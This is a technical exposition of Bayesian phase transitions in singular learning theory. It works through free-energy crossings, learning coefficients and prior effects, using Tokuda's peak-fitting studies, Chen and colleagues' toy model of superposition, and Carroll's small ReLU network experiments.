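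Tokuda, Nagata and Okada (2020), in *Intrinsic regularization effect in Bayesian nonlinear regression scaled by observed data*, give an example in which the posterior skips an intermediate solution. They fitted curves with zero, one or two peaks to data from a function with two overlapping peaks. They varied the number of observations divided by the noise variance, which plays the role of n. To remove random variation between datasets, they replaced the squared error on a noisy sample with its noiseless value. When the peaks were close together, the preferred number of peaks went from zero to one to two as this ratio increased. When the centres were more than about 0.8 on either side of the midpoint, it went directly from zero to two.

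The hull rule explains this. The models with zero, one and two peaks have learning coefficients of 0, 3/2 and 3. When the two true peaks are close together, the one-peak model fits them well, so its loss is far below the line joining the other two models. When they are far apart, it can fit only one of them, so about half the loss remains and the model lies almost on the line. This compares separate models, but the two-peak model goes through similar stages by itself. Tokuda and colleagues measured its effective learning coefficient from the fluctuations of the squared error under the posterior and found that it was about 1.5 in the intermediate range and about 3 after the last transition.

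Unequal constants weaken the rule. For B to dominate at n = 282 with an excess loss of 0.07, its constant would have to be about 2.8 lower than those of A and C. That corresponds to a factor of 17 in prior mass, which is quite possible.

### What the neglected terms do

With the constants restored, the equation becomes

n = R(log n + Δc/Δλ),

so the constant matters if Δc/Δλ is not small compared with log n. The next table shows the effect on the two cases with a loss gap of 0.01. In its last row, Δc is zero but the simple phase has multiplicity 2 instead of 1, which lowers its free energy by log log n.

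| Change | n_cr for Δλ = 0.25 | n_cr for Δλ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 9,118 |
| Δc = 1 | 237 | 9,230 |
| Δc = −1 | no crossing | 9,006 |
| Simple phase has multiplicity 2 | 320 | 9,366 |

A change of 1 in the free energy shifts the second crossing by about 1 percent but can double the first or eliminate it. Chen and colleagues report an intermediate effect. For two phases with Δλ = 2 and a loss gap of 0.035, they estimate Δc = 1.62 from the prior alone, which moves n_cr from 327 to 380. They treat the log log n term as part of the constant, which is reasonable over a limited range because log log n rises by only 0.29 between n = 1,000 and n = 10,000.

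The constants stay bounded as n grows, but they may not be small, even when Δλ is large, because Δc may grow with Δλ. *Math for AI safety* gives the random part of the remainder for a regular model with d parameters. In the limit it is minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, which has mean −d/2, or −λ. If a similar term applied to both phases, it would contribute −1 to Δc/Δλ however large Δλ was, and would lower n_cr from 9,118 to about 7,990. The prior and the curvature of the loss add further contributions that can also scale with the number of effective parameters.

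### Variation between datasets

Watanabe gives the free energy averaged over datasets. Its leading term contains the population loss, as does the equation for n_cr, so n_cr is the sample size at which the average log-odds are zero, provided that Δc includes the average of the random remainder. The log-odds for a particular dataset can cross zero at a different sample size.

If v matches the true distribution and u is close to it, the log-likelihood ratio has a variance of about 2|ΔL| per example, so its standard deviation over the sample is √(2n|ΔL|). For two fixed phases this grows like √n and eventually exceeds log n. But what matters for the transition is its size at the crossing, where n|ΔL| equals Δλ log n. The standard deviation there is

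√(2Δλ log n_cr).

If the loss gap shrinks while Δλ stays fixed, n_cr increases, and this fluctuation grows only like the square root of log n_cr. A well-defined crossing requires the fluctuation to be small compared with Δλ log n_cr, the size of the two terms that balance, so Δλ log n_cr must be well above 2. The condition log n_cr > 2Δλ only ensures that the fluctuation is smaller than log n_cr.

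For Δλ = 10, the balancing terms are both about 91 and the standard deviation is 13.5. Dividing the standard deviation by the slope of the log-odds gives a shift of about 1,500 samples in either direction, three times the width of the changeover. The posterior therefore switches fairly abruptly in any one dataset, but the sample size at which it switches varies between datasets. For Δλ = 0.25, the typical shift is about 200 samples, which is more than n_cr. The posterior can also switch back and forth as a single dataset grows, because its log-odds follow a random walk with a drift.

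*Mesoscopic Bayesian Inference by Solvable Models* (Katakami, Kashiwamura and colleagues, 2024) calculates this variation exactly for two regular models, y = ax and y = ax + b, with known Gaussian noise and uniform priors. The difference between their free energies depends on the data only through the estimated intercept. Here Δλ is 1/2 and the loss gap is b² divided by twice the noise variance.

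Suppose that the true intercept is 0.1, the noise variance is 1 and the prior for b runs from −1 to 1. If the estimated intercept equals the true one, their formula gives a tie at n ≈ 594, and the equation without the constant gives 647. But the models tie at about n = 115 if the estimate is one standard error too high, and at about n = 1,290 if it is one standard error too low. Errors of this size are common, and they change the critical sample size by a factor of 11.

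Katakami and colleagues also drew 100,000 values of the free energy difference at each of three sample sizes, with a true intercept of 1. For that intercept R is 1, so the equation without the constant predicts that the simpler model never has the lower free energy. But it did in many of the draws at n = 5, though almost never at n = 100. The prior and sampling noise can thus give a simple solution the lower free energy at small n, even where the leading terms predict no transition.

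The estimate √(2n|ΔL|) fails if both phases are wrong in different ways, because two distributions can have nearly equal losses and still be far apart. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) analyses the extreme case, in which several different distributions tie for the lowest loss, like the Gaussians with means 1 and −1. The free energy then has a random term proportional to √n, which grows faster than the λ log n term. The λ is that of the optimum that happens to fit the sample best, so complexity has little influence on which optimum the posterior favours.

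### Can an asymptotic formula describe a transition at finite n?

Watanabe's theorem describes the limit of large n, where the posterior has already concentrated on the phase with the lowest loss. It gives no error bound at the finite n where a switch happens, so strictly speaking, it does not imply a transition at any particular n.

The expansion within one phase becomes accurate once n times the depth of its basin is well above 1, because the posterior there has then concentrated near the minimum. The posterior switches phases when n times the loss gap reaches Δλ log n. If the basins are deep and their minima have nearly equal loss, the expansion is accurate long before the switch.

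"Large n" in the theorem can mean a number far smaller than n_cr. In the model with a single weight and minima at −1 and 1, the basins have a depth of 1 and the values at the minima differ by 0.001. Without sampling noise, the asymptotic expression for each phase is within half a percent of the exact integral at n = 4, while the crossing is at about n = 1,900. For a neural network, though, nobody knows in advance how deep the basins are, and a region may contain several degenerate sets that matter at different sample sizes.

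The argument might be made rigorous by shrinking the loss gap in proportion to log n/n as n grows, but this would require an error bound that is uniform over the whole sequence. The loss and complexity terms would stay in balance as both increased, so a bounded error would become negligible beside them. Watanabe's theorem does not provide the uniform bound, because it holds for one fixed truth and one fixed region, and shrinking the gap changes the truth or the phases.

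The other half of the objection, that the phase with the lowest loss always dominates the posterior eventually, is true. It limits internal model selection to describing which phases dominate before that happens. This is still useful, because in a model with a long series of phases whose losses differ by less and less, the last transition may need more data than anyone will collect.

The formula is most reliable for transitions at large n. An error of 1 in the free energy difference changes n_cr by a fraction of about 1/(Δλ(log n_cr − 1)), which shrinks as either Δλ or n_cr grows. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by plotting free energy curves. Their predicted crossings at large n barely move when they vary the learning coefficients and constants, and sampling confirms one of them, a switch between two polygon-shaped solutions. At small n, slight changes in the same quantities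 determine whether the curves cross at all, and Chen and colleagues could not tell whether two of the transitions they examined occur.

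## The posterior over polygons in the toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues were the first to test these predictions in detail in a small neural network. The network is simple enough that they could write its population loss as an explicit formula, find many of its critical points and calculate several learning coefficients exactly. They then predicted the sample size at which the posterior should switch from one solution to another, and sampled from the posterior to check.

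### Six features in two dimensions

The network is called the toy model of superposition (TMS). It is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions to hold them. Here the input x has six entries, one per feature, and the network compresses them to the two numbers Wx, where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns. It reconstructs the input as

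f(x, w) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The 18 parameters in w are the 12 entries of W and the six biases in b. The loss is the average squared distance between x and f(x, w).

The inputs are as sparse as possible, with exactly one nonzero entry each. Every feature is equally likely to be active, and the active feature's value μ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Each column W_i of the matrix is an arrow in the plane and represents feature i. When feature i has the value μ, output j equals ReLU(μ W_i·W_j + b_j). Ideally output i would equal μ and the other five would be zero. Two arrows at least 90 degrees apart do not interfere with each other, because their dot product is zero or negative and the ReLU turns negative values into zero. But a plane has room for only four such arrows. With five or six, neighbouring arrows partly activate each other's outputs. A negative bias suppresses this interference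 but adds some error to the active feature's output.

Suppose the six arrows each have length 1.32 and form a regular hexagon, the biases are all −0.62, and one feature has the value 0.8 while the rest are zero. The network reconstructs that feature as 0.777. Its two neighbours each have an output of 0.079 instead of zero, and the other three outputs are exactly zero. Without the biases, the neighbours' outputs would be about 0.70.

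### A catalogue of polygons

For six features, Chen and colleagues identified 18 families of critical points. In all of them, the outermost arrows form a regular polygon. A k-gon has k vertices, so it represents k features and ignores the rest. A plus sign marks each ignored feature whose bias is positive, as in the 5⁺-gon. Some versions of the 4-gon also have large negative biases at one or more vertices, which switch off the corresponding outputs. The authors do not claim that the list is complete. (Gradient descent also tends to pause near these polygons.)

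The loss is easiest to calculate for the standard 4-gon, whose arrows have length 1 and whose biases are zero at the vertices. It reconstructs four features perfectly and outputs zero for the other two. When one of those two is active, the average squared error is the mean of μ², which is 1/3. This happens a third of the time, so the loss is 1/9, or about 0.111.

A 5-gon leaves only one feature unrepresented. That feature contributes 1/18, or 0.0556, to the total loss of 0.0687. The five features it represents have a mean squared error of 0.016 each. In the 6-gon this error is three times as large, 0.048, because the arrows are closer together, but the network represents all six features.

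The 5⁺-gon improves slightly on the 5-gon. Its positive bias makes the output for the ignored feature a constant 1/12, which is that feature's average value over all inputs. This lowers the loss by 1/144, or about 0.0069.

| Polygon | Loss L | Learning coefficient λ | Half the squared length of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.624 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.628 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.378 |

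The last column matters for the prior. Its entry for the 5-gon is the smallest possible value, since the bias of the ignored feature can be any negative number.

The catalogue omits a hexagon with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1, but this hexagon does not compete with the 6-gon in the posterior that Chen and colleagues studied. Neubauer and Assis, who ran thousands of training runs on the same architecture, point out the omission and say that this hexagon is the global minimum. They quote Chen's explanation that it is on a boundary where the loss is not analytic. But Neubauer and Assis use inputs that contain only zeros and ones, and the hexagon perfectly reconstructs a single feature with the value 1. In Chen and colleagues' setting, μ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the hexagon's loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, which is worse than the 5-gon's. It also isn't a critical point there, because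 raising the biases slightly lowers the loss.

### Why the hexagon's learning coefficient is higher by 3/2

The loss at each of the three polygons in the table is quadratic in some directions and flat in the rest, so λ is half the number of quadratic directions.

Rotating all six arrows together doesn't change their lengths or the angles between them, so the loss stays the same. At the 6-gon this is the only flat direction. The loss rises in the other 17 directions, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5.

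The 5-gon has three more flat directions, all belonging to the feature it ignores. If that feature's bias is negative enough and its arrow short enough, its output stays at zero and its arrow does not activate the other outputs. The arrow's two coordinates and the bias can then vary freely within some region. Four of the 18 directions are therefore flat, so λ = 14/2 = 7.

The 5⁺-gon lacks this freedom. The output for its ignored feature is always active, so the bias must be exactly 1/12 to give the best constant guess. The arrow must have zero length, or the output would vary with the other features. These constraints again fix three parameters, so λ returns to 8.5. By this measure, the 5⁺-gon is as complex as the 6-gon, even though it represents one fewer feature.

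Chen and colleagues confirmed these counts by calculating the matrix of second derivatives. The 4-gon is harder to analyse because its neighbouring arrows are exactly 90 degrees apart, where they are just about to interfere, so the second derivatives depend on the direction of approach. For a network with only four features, this gives four possible values of λ, from 4 to 5.5. With six features, the exact value is unknown, and Chen and colleagues used a sampling estimate of 5.3.

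### Predicting the switch

Moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon lowers the loss by 0.02055 and raises λ by 1.5. If the constants were equal, the critical sample size would be about 445.

The constants differ because of the prior, which is a standard normal distribution on each parameter. Its density at w is proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/2), so minus its logarithm is half the squared length of w, up to a constant that is the same for every polygon. The 6-gon has more and longer arrows and larger biases than the 5-gon, and its prior density is lower by a factor of about 16. Chen and colleagues take this difference as the whole of Δc:

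Δc = 6.37767 − 3.62417 = 2.7535.

The equation for the critical sample size becomes

−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0,

and its solution is n_cr ≈ 601. At that point the 6-gon's lower loss is worth 12.35 units of free energy. Its complexity costs 9.60 and the prior costs the remaining 2.75.

The changeover should be fairly gradual. The 6-gon's share of the two phases' combined posterior mass rises from 10 percent at about n = 477 to 90 percent at about n = 721.

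The 5⁺-gon should have almost none of the posterior. It has the same λ as the 6-gon and a higher loss, so it lies above the convex hull. Its short parameter vector gives it an advantage under the prior, and the formula predicts that it has more posterior mass than the 6-gon until about n = 202. But the 5-gon has far more than either then, and the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon only near n = 1,600, long after the 6-gon has overtaken both. For n above 100, the 5⁺-gon's predicted share among these three phases is never more than about 0.3 percent.

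### Sampling the posterior

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues used the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard algorithm that uses the gradient of the log posterior to move far between samples. They generated ten datasets for each sample size and ran six chains on each dataset from random starting points. Each chain ran for 5,000 steps after a warm-up of 500. They kept every tenth step, which left 3,000 parameter settings per dataset.

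They then assigned each setting to a phase. The number of corners of the convex hull of the six arrows gave k, and the number of positive biases gave the number of plus signs. They averaged each phase's share over the ten datasets and compared it with the share that the free energy formula predicts.

The 5-gon had the most mass at n = 500 and the 6-gon at n = 700. The two curves crossed between n = 600 and n = 700, slightly above the predicted 601.

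Counting corners and signs can misclassify a setting, because a sample may have five outer arrows and no positive biases without being near the 5-gon. The authors therefore also checked the samples with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that similar ones are close together. Their measure of similarity ignored rotations of the whole figure and the order of the features, because neither affects the loss. They inspected several samples from each cluster and found that, for n above 400, the samples were close to known critical points.

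At n = 1,000, for example, the largest cluster consisted of 6-gons with biases near the optimal value. A smaller cluster contained 5-gons, some of which had a short sixth arrow. Those with a sixth arrow still belong to the 5-gon phase because the sixth bias was negative enough to keep the corresponding output at zero. There were also a few 5⁺-gons, consistent with the prediction that this phase exists but never dominates.

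The same tests with fewer features agreed with the theory. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss, and it dominated at every sample size. With five features, the posterior switched from the 4-gon, which has a loss of 0.0667, to the 5-gon, which has a loss of 0.0158. This is a weaker test of the timing because the equation puts the switch between about n = 190 and n = 380, depending on which of four possible learning coefficients is used for the 4-gon.

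The crossing also varies between datasets. Most of the loss gap between a given 5-gon and the 6-gon comes from the one ignored feature, and some samples contain more large values of that feature than others. At n = 600 this gives the log-odds a standard deviation of about 4.2, which is equivalent to moving the crossing by about 230 samples in either direction. Using ten datasets reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it, so a gap of 50 samples between the predicted and observed crossings could easily be due to chance.

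### Why the results below 400 are unreliable

The comparison covers sample sizes from about 100 upwards, but Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the results below 400.

First, other phases start to matter. Versions of the 4-gon with large negative biases have a high loss but a very low learning coefficient, and under the formula they have a noticeable share of the posterior mass only when n is below 400. The classification scheme does not separate them from the ordinary 4-gon, and there may be other uncatalogued high-loss critical points.

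The posterior is also more spread out when data are scarce, so more of the samples are far from any critical point. Some are near a border between two regions, where a small change in one arrow changes the number of corners. Others have little in common with the polygon they are labelled as. The share of samples labelled "5-gon" is then no longer a good measure of the posterior mass near the 5-gon.

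The local free energy formula is also less accurate at small n, so agreement or disagreement between the two sets of curves at n = 200 would be weak evidence. The chains begin to get stuck in a single phase when n is in the thousands, so the usable range of n is fairly narrow, though it happens to include the switch from 5-gon to 6-gon.

### An unresolved factor of two

The calculation contains an inconsistency that could change the prediction by a factor of about two. The paper defines the likelihood as a Gaussian proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x, w)‖²), so the negative log-likelihood is half the squared error. But the losses in the table must be the full squared error, because the ignored feature contributes 1/18 to the loss of the 5-gon and would contribute 1/36 if the factor of 1/2 were included.

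The free energy uses the negative log-likelihood, so with the likelihood as printed the loss gap should be 0.010275 instead of 0.02055, and the equation becomes

−0.010275n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0.

Its solution is about 1,317, roughly twice the sample size at which the switch occurred. (Halving the loss also halves its curvature, which changes the constant. Allowing for this gives exactly twice the original prediction, or about 1,202.)

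If the sampler used the full squared error, the prediction of 601 is consistent with the experiment, and the only mistake is in the printed likelihood. If it used the printed likelihood, the correct prediction is 1,200 or more, and the agreement between 601 and the experiment is a coincidence. The two predictions differ widely at n = 1,000. With the printed likelihood's factor of 1/2, the 5-gon should still have about 94 percent of the posterior mass there, but the samples were mostly 6-gons.

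Concluding that the sampler used the full squared error requires assuming that the formula is accurate, which is what the experiment was supposed to test.

No later version of the paper appears to settle the matter. In June 2026, a co-author's web page still listed the work by Chen and colleagues as a preprint from October 2023. The listing has a link for code but no mention of which likelihood the sampler used. Neubauer and Assis write that they reproduced the paper's results before starting their own experiments, but they report only training runs, not samples from the posterior. Running the sampler with each likelihood and comparing the crossings would easily answer the question.

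### What the constant leaves out

The rest of the prediction is inexact because the prior density at each polygon is only one part of the constant, and this makes the factor of two harder to resolve. Chen and colleagues assume that the prior density is the largest part.

For these two polygons, one can estimate some of what is missing. The posterior mass near a polygon also depends on how steeply the loss rises around it and, for the 5-gon, on the size of the region in which the ignored feature's arrow and bias can vary freely. Approximating the posterior by a Gaussian in the curved directions and integrating the prior over the flat ones adds about −7.5 to Δc in the limit of large n. This is larger than the prior term of 2.75 and has the opposite sign, so it favours the 6-gon. It arises mainly because the loss is shallow around both polygons, which makes the penalty for the 6-gon's three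 extra constraints smaller than 1.5 log n, and because the 5-gon's flat region holds only about 1.4 percent of the prior mass for those three parameters.

This correction alone would lower the crossing to just over n = 100, which the samples clearly rule out. The correction is too large at realistic sample sizes because the loss rises very slowly at the edge of the flat region. With a few hundred examples, the flat region around the 5-gon is effectively larger than the limiting calculation assumes.

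Variation between datasets also favours the 5-gon. The network can ignore any one of the six features, and the posterior concentrates on the choice with the lowest loss on the sample. At n = 600 this can lower the 5-gon's free energy by several units. The formula does not include this effect because it uses the population loss, which is the same for all six choices.

These corrections partly cancel, but each is big enough to move the crossing by a hundred samples or more, since one unit of free energy moves it by about 55 samples near n = 600. The close match between 601 and the observed range is therefore partly luck, whichever likelihood the sampler used, and we can't tell from the observed crossing which one it used.

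The evidence for the switch is much stronger than the evidence for its predicted location. At n = 500 most of the posterior mass was near the 5-gon, even though the 6-gon has lower loss. The difference in λ, combined with the effect of the prior, can explain this, whereas loss alone cannot.

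## Small models in which the true function changes

The posterior can also move from one phase to another while the number of examples stays fixed, if the true distribution changes. Two phases then tie at a critical loss gap:

|ΔL| = (Δλ log n + Δc)/n.

Suppose the true function changes gradually, so that the simple phase fits it better and better. The simple phase overtakes the complex one once its excess loss falls below a critical value, even though the complex phase still fits better. In the one-weight model with minima at −1 and 1, this critical value is about 0.00175 at n = 1,000.

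### First-order and second-order transitions

Carroll's 2021 master's thesis, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, demonstrated two kinds of phase transition in small ReLU networks by varying the true function, as Carroll explains in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, a web page of research summaries. In a first-order transition, two separate phases exchange dominance. In a second-order transition, two phases merge, a new one appears or an old one disappears.

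The names come from physics, where a transition is nth-order if the nth derivative of the free energy is the lowest one that jumps. Only an infinitely large system has such jumps. Tokuda and colleagues let the amount of data grow but not the number of parameters, so they place the transitions in their curve-fitting problem outside this classification. They rely on Watanabe's looser definition of a phase transition as a drastic change in the shape of the posterior.

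Some work on neural networks applies the same names to the training loss, without a posterior. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that competition between prediction error and model complexity gives second-order transitions in networks with one hidden layer and first-order ones in deeper networks. The network f(x) = abx, for example, has a second-order transition. If we add a penalty of (γ/2)(a² + b²) to its loss, the best value of ab is zero until the true slope c exceeds γ, and then grows continuously as c − γ. With three weights instead of two, the best product jumps from zero to a positive value.

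### Two minima that merge

Suppose a model predicts a single number as w², the true value is c, and the noise has variance one. The excess loss is

K(w) = ½(w² − c)².

For positive c there are two minima, at √c and −√c, each with learning coefficient λ = 1/2. They move towards each other as c falls and merge at c = 0, where K = ½w⁴ and λ = 1/4. For negative c the only minimum is at w = 0, and it is regular, so λ is 1/2 again.

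This is a second-order transition in the physicists' sense too. As n grows, the free energy per example approaches the minimum of K, up to a constant. This minimum is zero for positive c and c²/2 for negative c, so its first derivative is continuous at c = 0 but its second derivative jumps.

At finite n, the two phases merge gradually as c approaches 0. The hill between the two minima has height c²/2, so the posterior density is lower at w = 0 than at the minima by a factor of exp(nc²/2). With 10,000 examples, this factor is about e^40 for c = 0.09 but only 1.65 for c = 0.01. The two phases are effectively one when c is below about 1/√n, which is also the precision with which n observations can measure c.

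The complexity penalty also changes continuously. For positive c, the free energy contains ½ log n + ½ log c. The second term is part of the constant when c is fixed, but at c = 1/√n it equals −¼ log n, so the total is ¼ log n, the same as at the merged minimum. Near a merger, one therefore can't treat such terms in the local free energy as constant.

### Two neurons that become one

Carroll's first experiment uses a network with two hidden neurons,

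f(x) = q_1 ReLU(w_1·x + b_1) + q_2 ReLU(w_2·x + b_2) + c,

whose two inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. It has nine parameters, each with a standard normal prior. The true function is

ReLU(x_1 cos θ + x_2 sin θ − 1/3) + ReLU(−x_1 cos θ + x_2 sin θ − 1/3).

At θ = 0 the input weights of the two true neurons point in opposite directions. They rotate towards each other as θ increases and coincide at θ = π/2. The true function is then 2ReLU(x_2 − 1/3), which one neuron can represent.

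A two-neuron model can represent this function in two ways. Carroll proves that a surplus neuron must either contribute only a constant or switch on along the same line as another neuron, with their slopes adding up to the required slope. Neither is possible in a network that needs all its neurons. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu likewise find in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* that only degenerate cases allow symmetries beyond the well-known ones of reordering neurons and rescaling their weights.

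To compare the two configurations, Carroll multiplied each neuron's input weights by the size of its output weight, which removes the freedom to rescale one against the other. The two resulting vectors have lengths near 0 and 2 in the degenerate phase, and both have lengths near 1 in the non-degenerate phase. For each θ, Carroll ran four trials with the No-U-Turn sampler and drew 20,000 samples in each.

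The degenerate phase overtook the other at θ ≈ 1.26 radians, or 72 degrees. The two true neurons still point 36 degrees apart at that angle, so a single neuron can match the true function closely but not exactly. Using 2ReLU(x_2 sin θ − 1/3) instead of the true function gives a mean squared error of cos³θ/(12 sin θ) for θ near π/2, which is 0.0025 at θ = 1.26. The error is small because the two functions differ only in a thin wedge between the lines where the true neurons switch on. The critical angle depends on the sample size and the noise, and it would be closer to π/2 with more data.

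The result also depends on how one sorts the samples. The best single neuron has a slope of roughly 2 sin θ, which falls from 1.90 at the crossing to 1.68 at θ = 1, while the category for the degenerate phase stays centred on a length of 2. Some single-neuron solutions may therefore fall outside that category before they lose their posterior mass. Carroll did find more unclassified samples at intermediate angles.

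The prior may also have an influence, since a normal distribution centred on zero favours neurons with small weights. Carroll tried a wider prior and saw the same behaviour, although the chains became less stable.

At θ = π/2 both phases contain exact solutions, yet the non-degenerate phase had very little posterior probability. Explaining this requires a measure of complexity for ReLU networks, which the standard theory doesn't provide.

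### Complexity when the loss is not analytic

Watanabe's theorem assumes that the log-likelihood is analytic in the parameters, meaning that a power series represents it around every point. The kink in ReLU can violate this assumption. Suppose the true function is 2ReLU(x_2 − 1/3) and the model's two neurons have output weights of 1, biases of −1/3 and input weights (s, 1) and (−s, 1). The mean squared error is then |s|³/12 for |s| up to 2/3. Its third derivative jumps at s = 0, so no power series represents it there. Hironaka's theorem therefore does not apply, so the usual argument that λ exists and is rational fails.

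Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, prove a bound that can stand in for λ. If a ReLU network generated the data and the model is at least as large, the average free energy satisfies

E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU log n + C,

where S is the entropy of the true distribution. For bounded inputs, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the network that generated the data, however many surplus layers the model has. In Carroll's experiment the smallest network that represents the truth has nine parameters for θ strictly between 0 and π/2, and five at θ = π/2. The bound therefore falls from 9/2 to 5/2.

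The proof doesn't need the change of variables, because integrating over only part of the parameter space can't increase the marginal likelihood, so any convenient part gives an upper bound on the free energy. Nagayasu and Watanabe choose a part where the surplus neurons have no effect on the output and their parameters can vary freely. ReLU never magnifies the difference between two inputs, so the loss rises at most quadratically in the other parameters, and each of these adds at most ½ log n to the free energy. Unbounded inputs can switch on a neuron that would otherwise stay off, which adds further constraints. For one needed neuron and one surplus neuron, these raise the bound on the coefficient of log n from 5/2 to 3.

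This is an upper bound for the whole model, and using 9/2 and 5/2 as the learning coefficients of two phases goes beyond what the theorem states. But this network is small enough to measure the scaling of volume directly:

| Configuration | Volume exponent |
|---|---|
| Two neurons with different boundaries | 7/2 |
| Two neurons with the same boundary | 8/3 |
| One neuron, with the other switched off | 2 |

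The first and last exponents are lower than the bounds because a neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing the function. The 8/3 comes from the loss growing only cubically as two shared boundaries move apart, so that each of the two directions contributes 1/3 instead of 1/2.

At θ = π/2, the odds of the shared-boundary configuration against the switched-off one therefore fall as n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants, this factor is 0.01 at n = 1,000, which would explain why Carroll found so little mass in the non-degenerate phase.

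### Three neurons that cancel

The second experiment uses a model with three hidden neurons and the same prior and sampling budget. The true neurons all have biases of −1/3, and their input weight vectors point at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The vectors at 60 and 300 degrees have length 1, while the length r of the one at 180 degrees varies from 1 to 3.

At r = 1 the three vectors add up to zero, which creates a second exact solution. Since ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, reversing the signs of all the input weights and biases adds exactly 1 to the function, and setting c = −1 cancels this. In a triangle around the centre, all three neurons are off in the original solution and on in the reversed one, where their slopes cancel.

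When r is above 1, the slopes no longer cancel, and the reversed network has an extra term of (r − 1)x_1. If nothing else changes, the mean squared error is (r − 1)²/3, or 1/3 at r = 2.

Carroll found that the cancelling phase had less posterior mass than the other phase even at r = 1, where both are exact, and that it never dominated, so no first-order transition occurred. By r ≈ 2 the cancelling phase had no samples left, and Carroll classifies its disappearance as a second-order transition.

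Carroll suspected that the two phases have the same learning coefficient and differ only in finer geometry. Counting parameters supports this. Each solution has 13 parameters and three rescaling freedoms, so ten directions change the function and λ = 5 for both. Part of the remaining difference comes from the prior, whose density at c = −1 is 0.61 times its density at c = 0. Carroll's calculation for a simpler network suggests that errors in the region where the neurons cancel also matter.

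The label "second-order" is less certain. A minimum can persist and still lose all its visible posterior mass, because that mass shrinks exponentially with n times the excess loss. For r slightly above 1, the reversed solution must still have a minimum nearby, since at r = 1 the loss curves upwards in every direction that changes the function. It would take a direct search for critical points to settle whether the minimum is gone by r = 2 or just fits too badly to appear among the samples.

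### One spectral peak or two

Scientists face the same problem when they read energy levels from the peaks of a spectrum. Two states with the same energy produce one peak, which an external magnetic field may split into two. If the split is small, noise can make the two peaks look like one. *Effects of Measurement Noise on Bayesian Spectral Deconvolution* (Tokuda, 2017) concludes that this apparent merging is a first-order phase transition.

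Tokuda and colleagues found that the preferred number of close peaks rises from zero to one to two as the noise falls. They call the first threshold the detection limit and the second the resolution limit. In one simulation, the true curve was the sum of two Gaussian peaks of equal height and width, centred at −0.25 and 0.25, each with a standard deviation of about 0.32. With 101 noisy points, the free energy was lowest for a one-peak model at the higher of two noise levels and for a two-peak model at the lower one. At zero separation the resolution limit disappears, because the two peaks add up to exactly one peak.

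A two-peak model can reproduce a single peak in much the same ways as Carroll's network can reproduce a single neuron. The two peaks can coincide and share the height, or one peak can have zero height or be so narrow or so far away that it misses every observed point. Between the two limits, the posterior of the two-peak model spreads over these parameter settings and is far from Gaussian.

Two close peaks are very hard to resolve because a single wider peak can closely match their sum. If the true centres are at −δ and δ, with δ well below the peak width, widening the single peak removes the part of the discrepancy proportional to δ². The remainder is proportional to δ⁴, so the squared error is proportional to δ⁸. Resolving peaks half as far apart therefore requires roughly 256 times as many observations, or a noise variance 256 times smaller.

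Whether to call this transition first-order depends on what one compares. The free energies of a one-peak model and a two-peak model cross, as those of two phases do. Within the two-peak model, though, no loss barrier separates the merged pair from the separated pair. If one moves the merged centres to −t and t while narrowing the peaks, the loss for small separations is roughly proportional to (δ⁴ − t⁴)², so it falls until t reaches δ. The merged pair is therefore at a saddle and isn't a phase in the strict sense. Swapping the two peaks gives a second, equivalent minimum at t = −δ, and the two minima merge as δ goes to zero, like those of the w² model. Carroll's single-neuron solution differs because a ReLU neuron that is firmly off stays off under small changes to its weights, so such changes can't lower the loss.

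The number of peaks selected depends on the noise level the analyst assumes as well as the true one. Tokuda simulated 301 points from a spectrum with three peaks and calculated the free energy for a wide range of assumed noise variances. The preferred number of peaks tended to rise as the assumed variance fell, because a smaller variance gives the misfit more weight relative to complexity. Estimating the variance from the same data gave a value within 3 percent of the true variance and the correct number of peaks.

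## Transitions driven by the prior and by temperature

Several settings, including the assumed noise variance and the prior, can move a transition while the data and the truth stay the same. The prior can act in two quite different ways.

A prior density that is continuous and positive everywhere affects only the constant c_α in a phase's local free energy. By a rule in Watanabe's review, multiplying the prior by a function that stays between two positive constants leaves λ unchanged. If the prior density is 100 times higher at one phase than at another, the first phase's free energy is lower by 4.6 at every n. For the transition with Δλ = 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, this difference moves the critical sample size of 9,118 by about 520 samples. In the toy model of superposition, halving the standard deviation of the normal prior would quadruple the prior's contribution to Δc, and by the same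 formula the switch from 5-gon to 6-gon would come near n = 1,040 instead of 601.

### Priors that change the learning coefficient

A prior that vanishes or diverges on the set of best parameters changes the learning coefficient λ, because λ measures how fast prior mass shrinks near a minimum. Suppose K(w) = w² and the prior density near zero is proportional to |w|^(α−1). The prior mass where K < ε is then proportional to ε^(α/2), so λ = α/2. A flat prior has α = 1 and gives the usual λ = 1/2. A prior that vanishes in proportion to |w| has α = 2 and λ = 1, and one that diverges like |w|^(−1/2) has α = 1/2 and λ = 1/4. Since α can be any positive number, λ need not be rational under such a prior. In the general formula, λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and the prior's exponent on u_j adds to h_j.

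More data does not make this effect negligible. A factor of 100 in prior density stays the same as n grows, while a difference of 1/2 in λ multiplies the odds by √n, which is 10 at n = 100 and 1,000 at n = 1,000,000.

### Surplus components in a mixture model

Mixture models are the best-studied case. A mixture with k components has the density Σ p_j g(x|γ_j), where the weights p_j add up to 1 and each γ_j has d parameters. If the true distribution needs only k_0 < k components, the model can represent it exactly either by giving the surplus components zero weight or by having them duplicate real components and share their weight.

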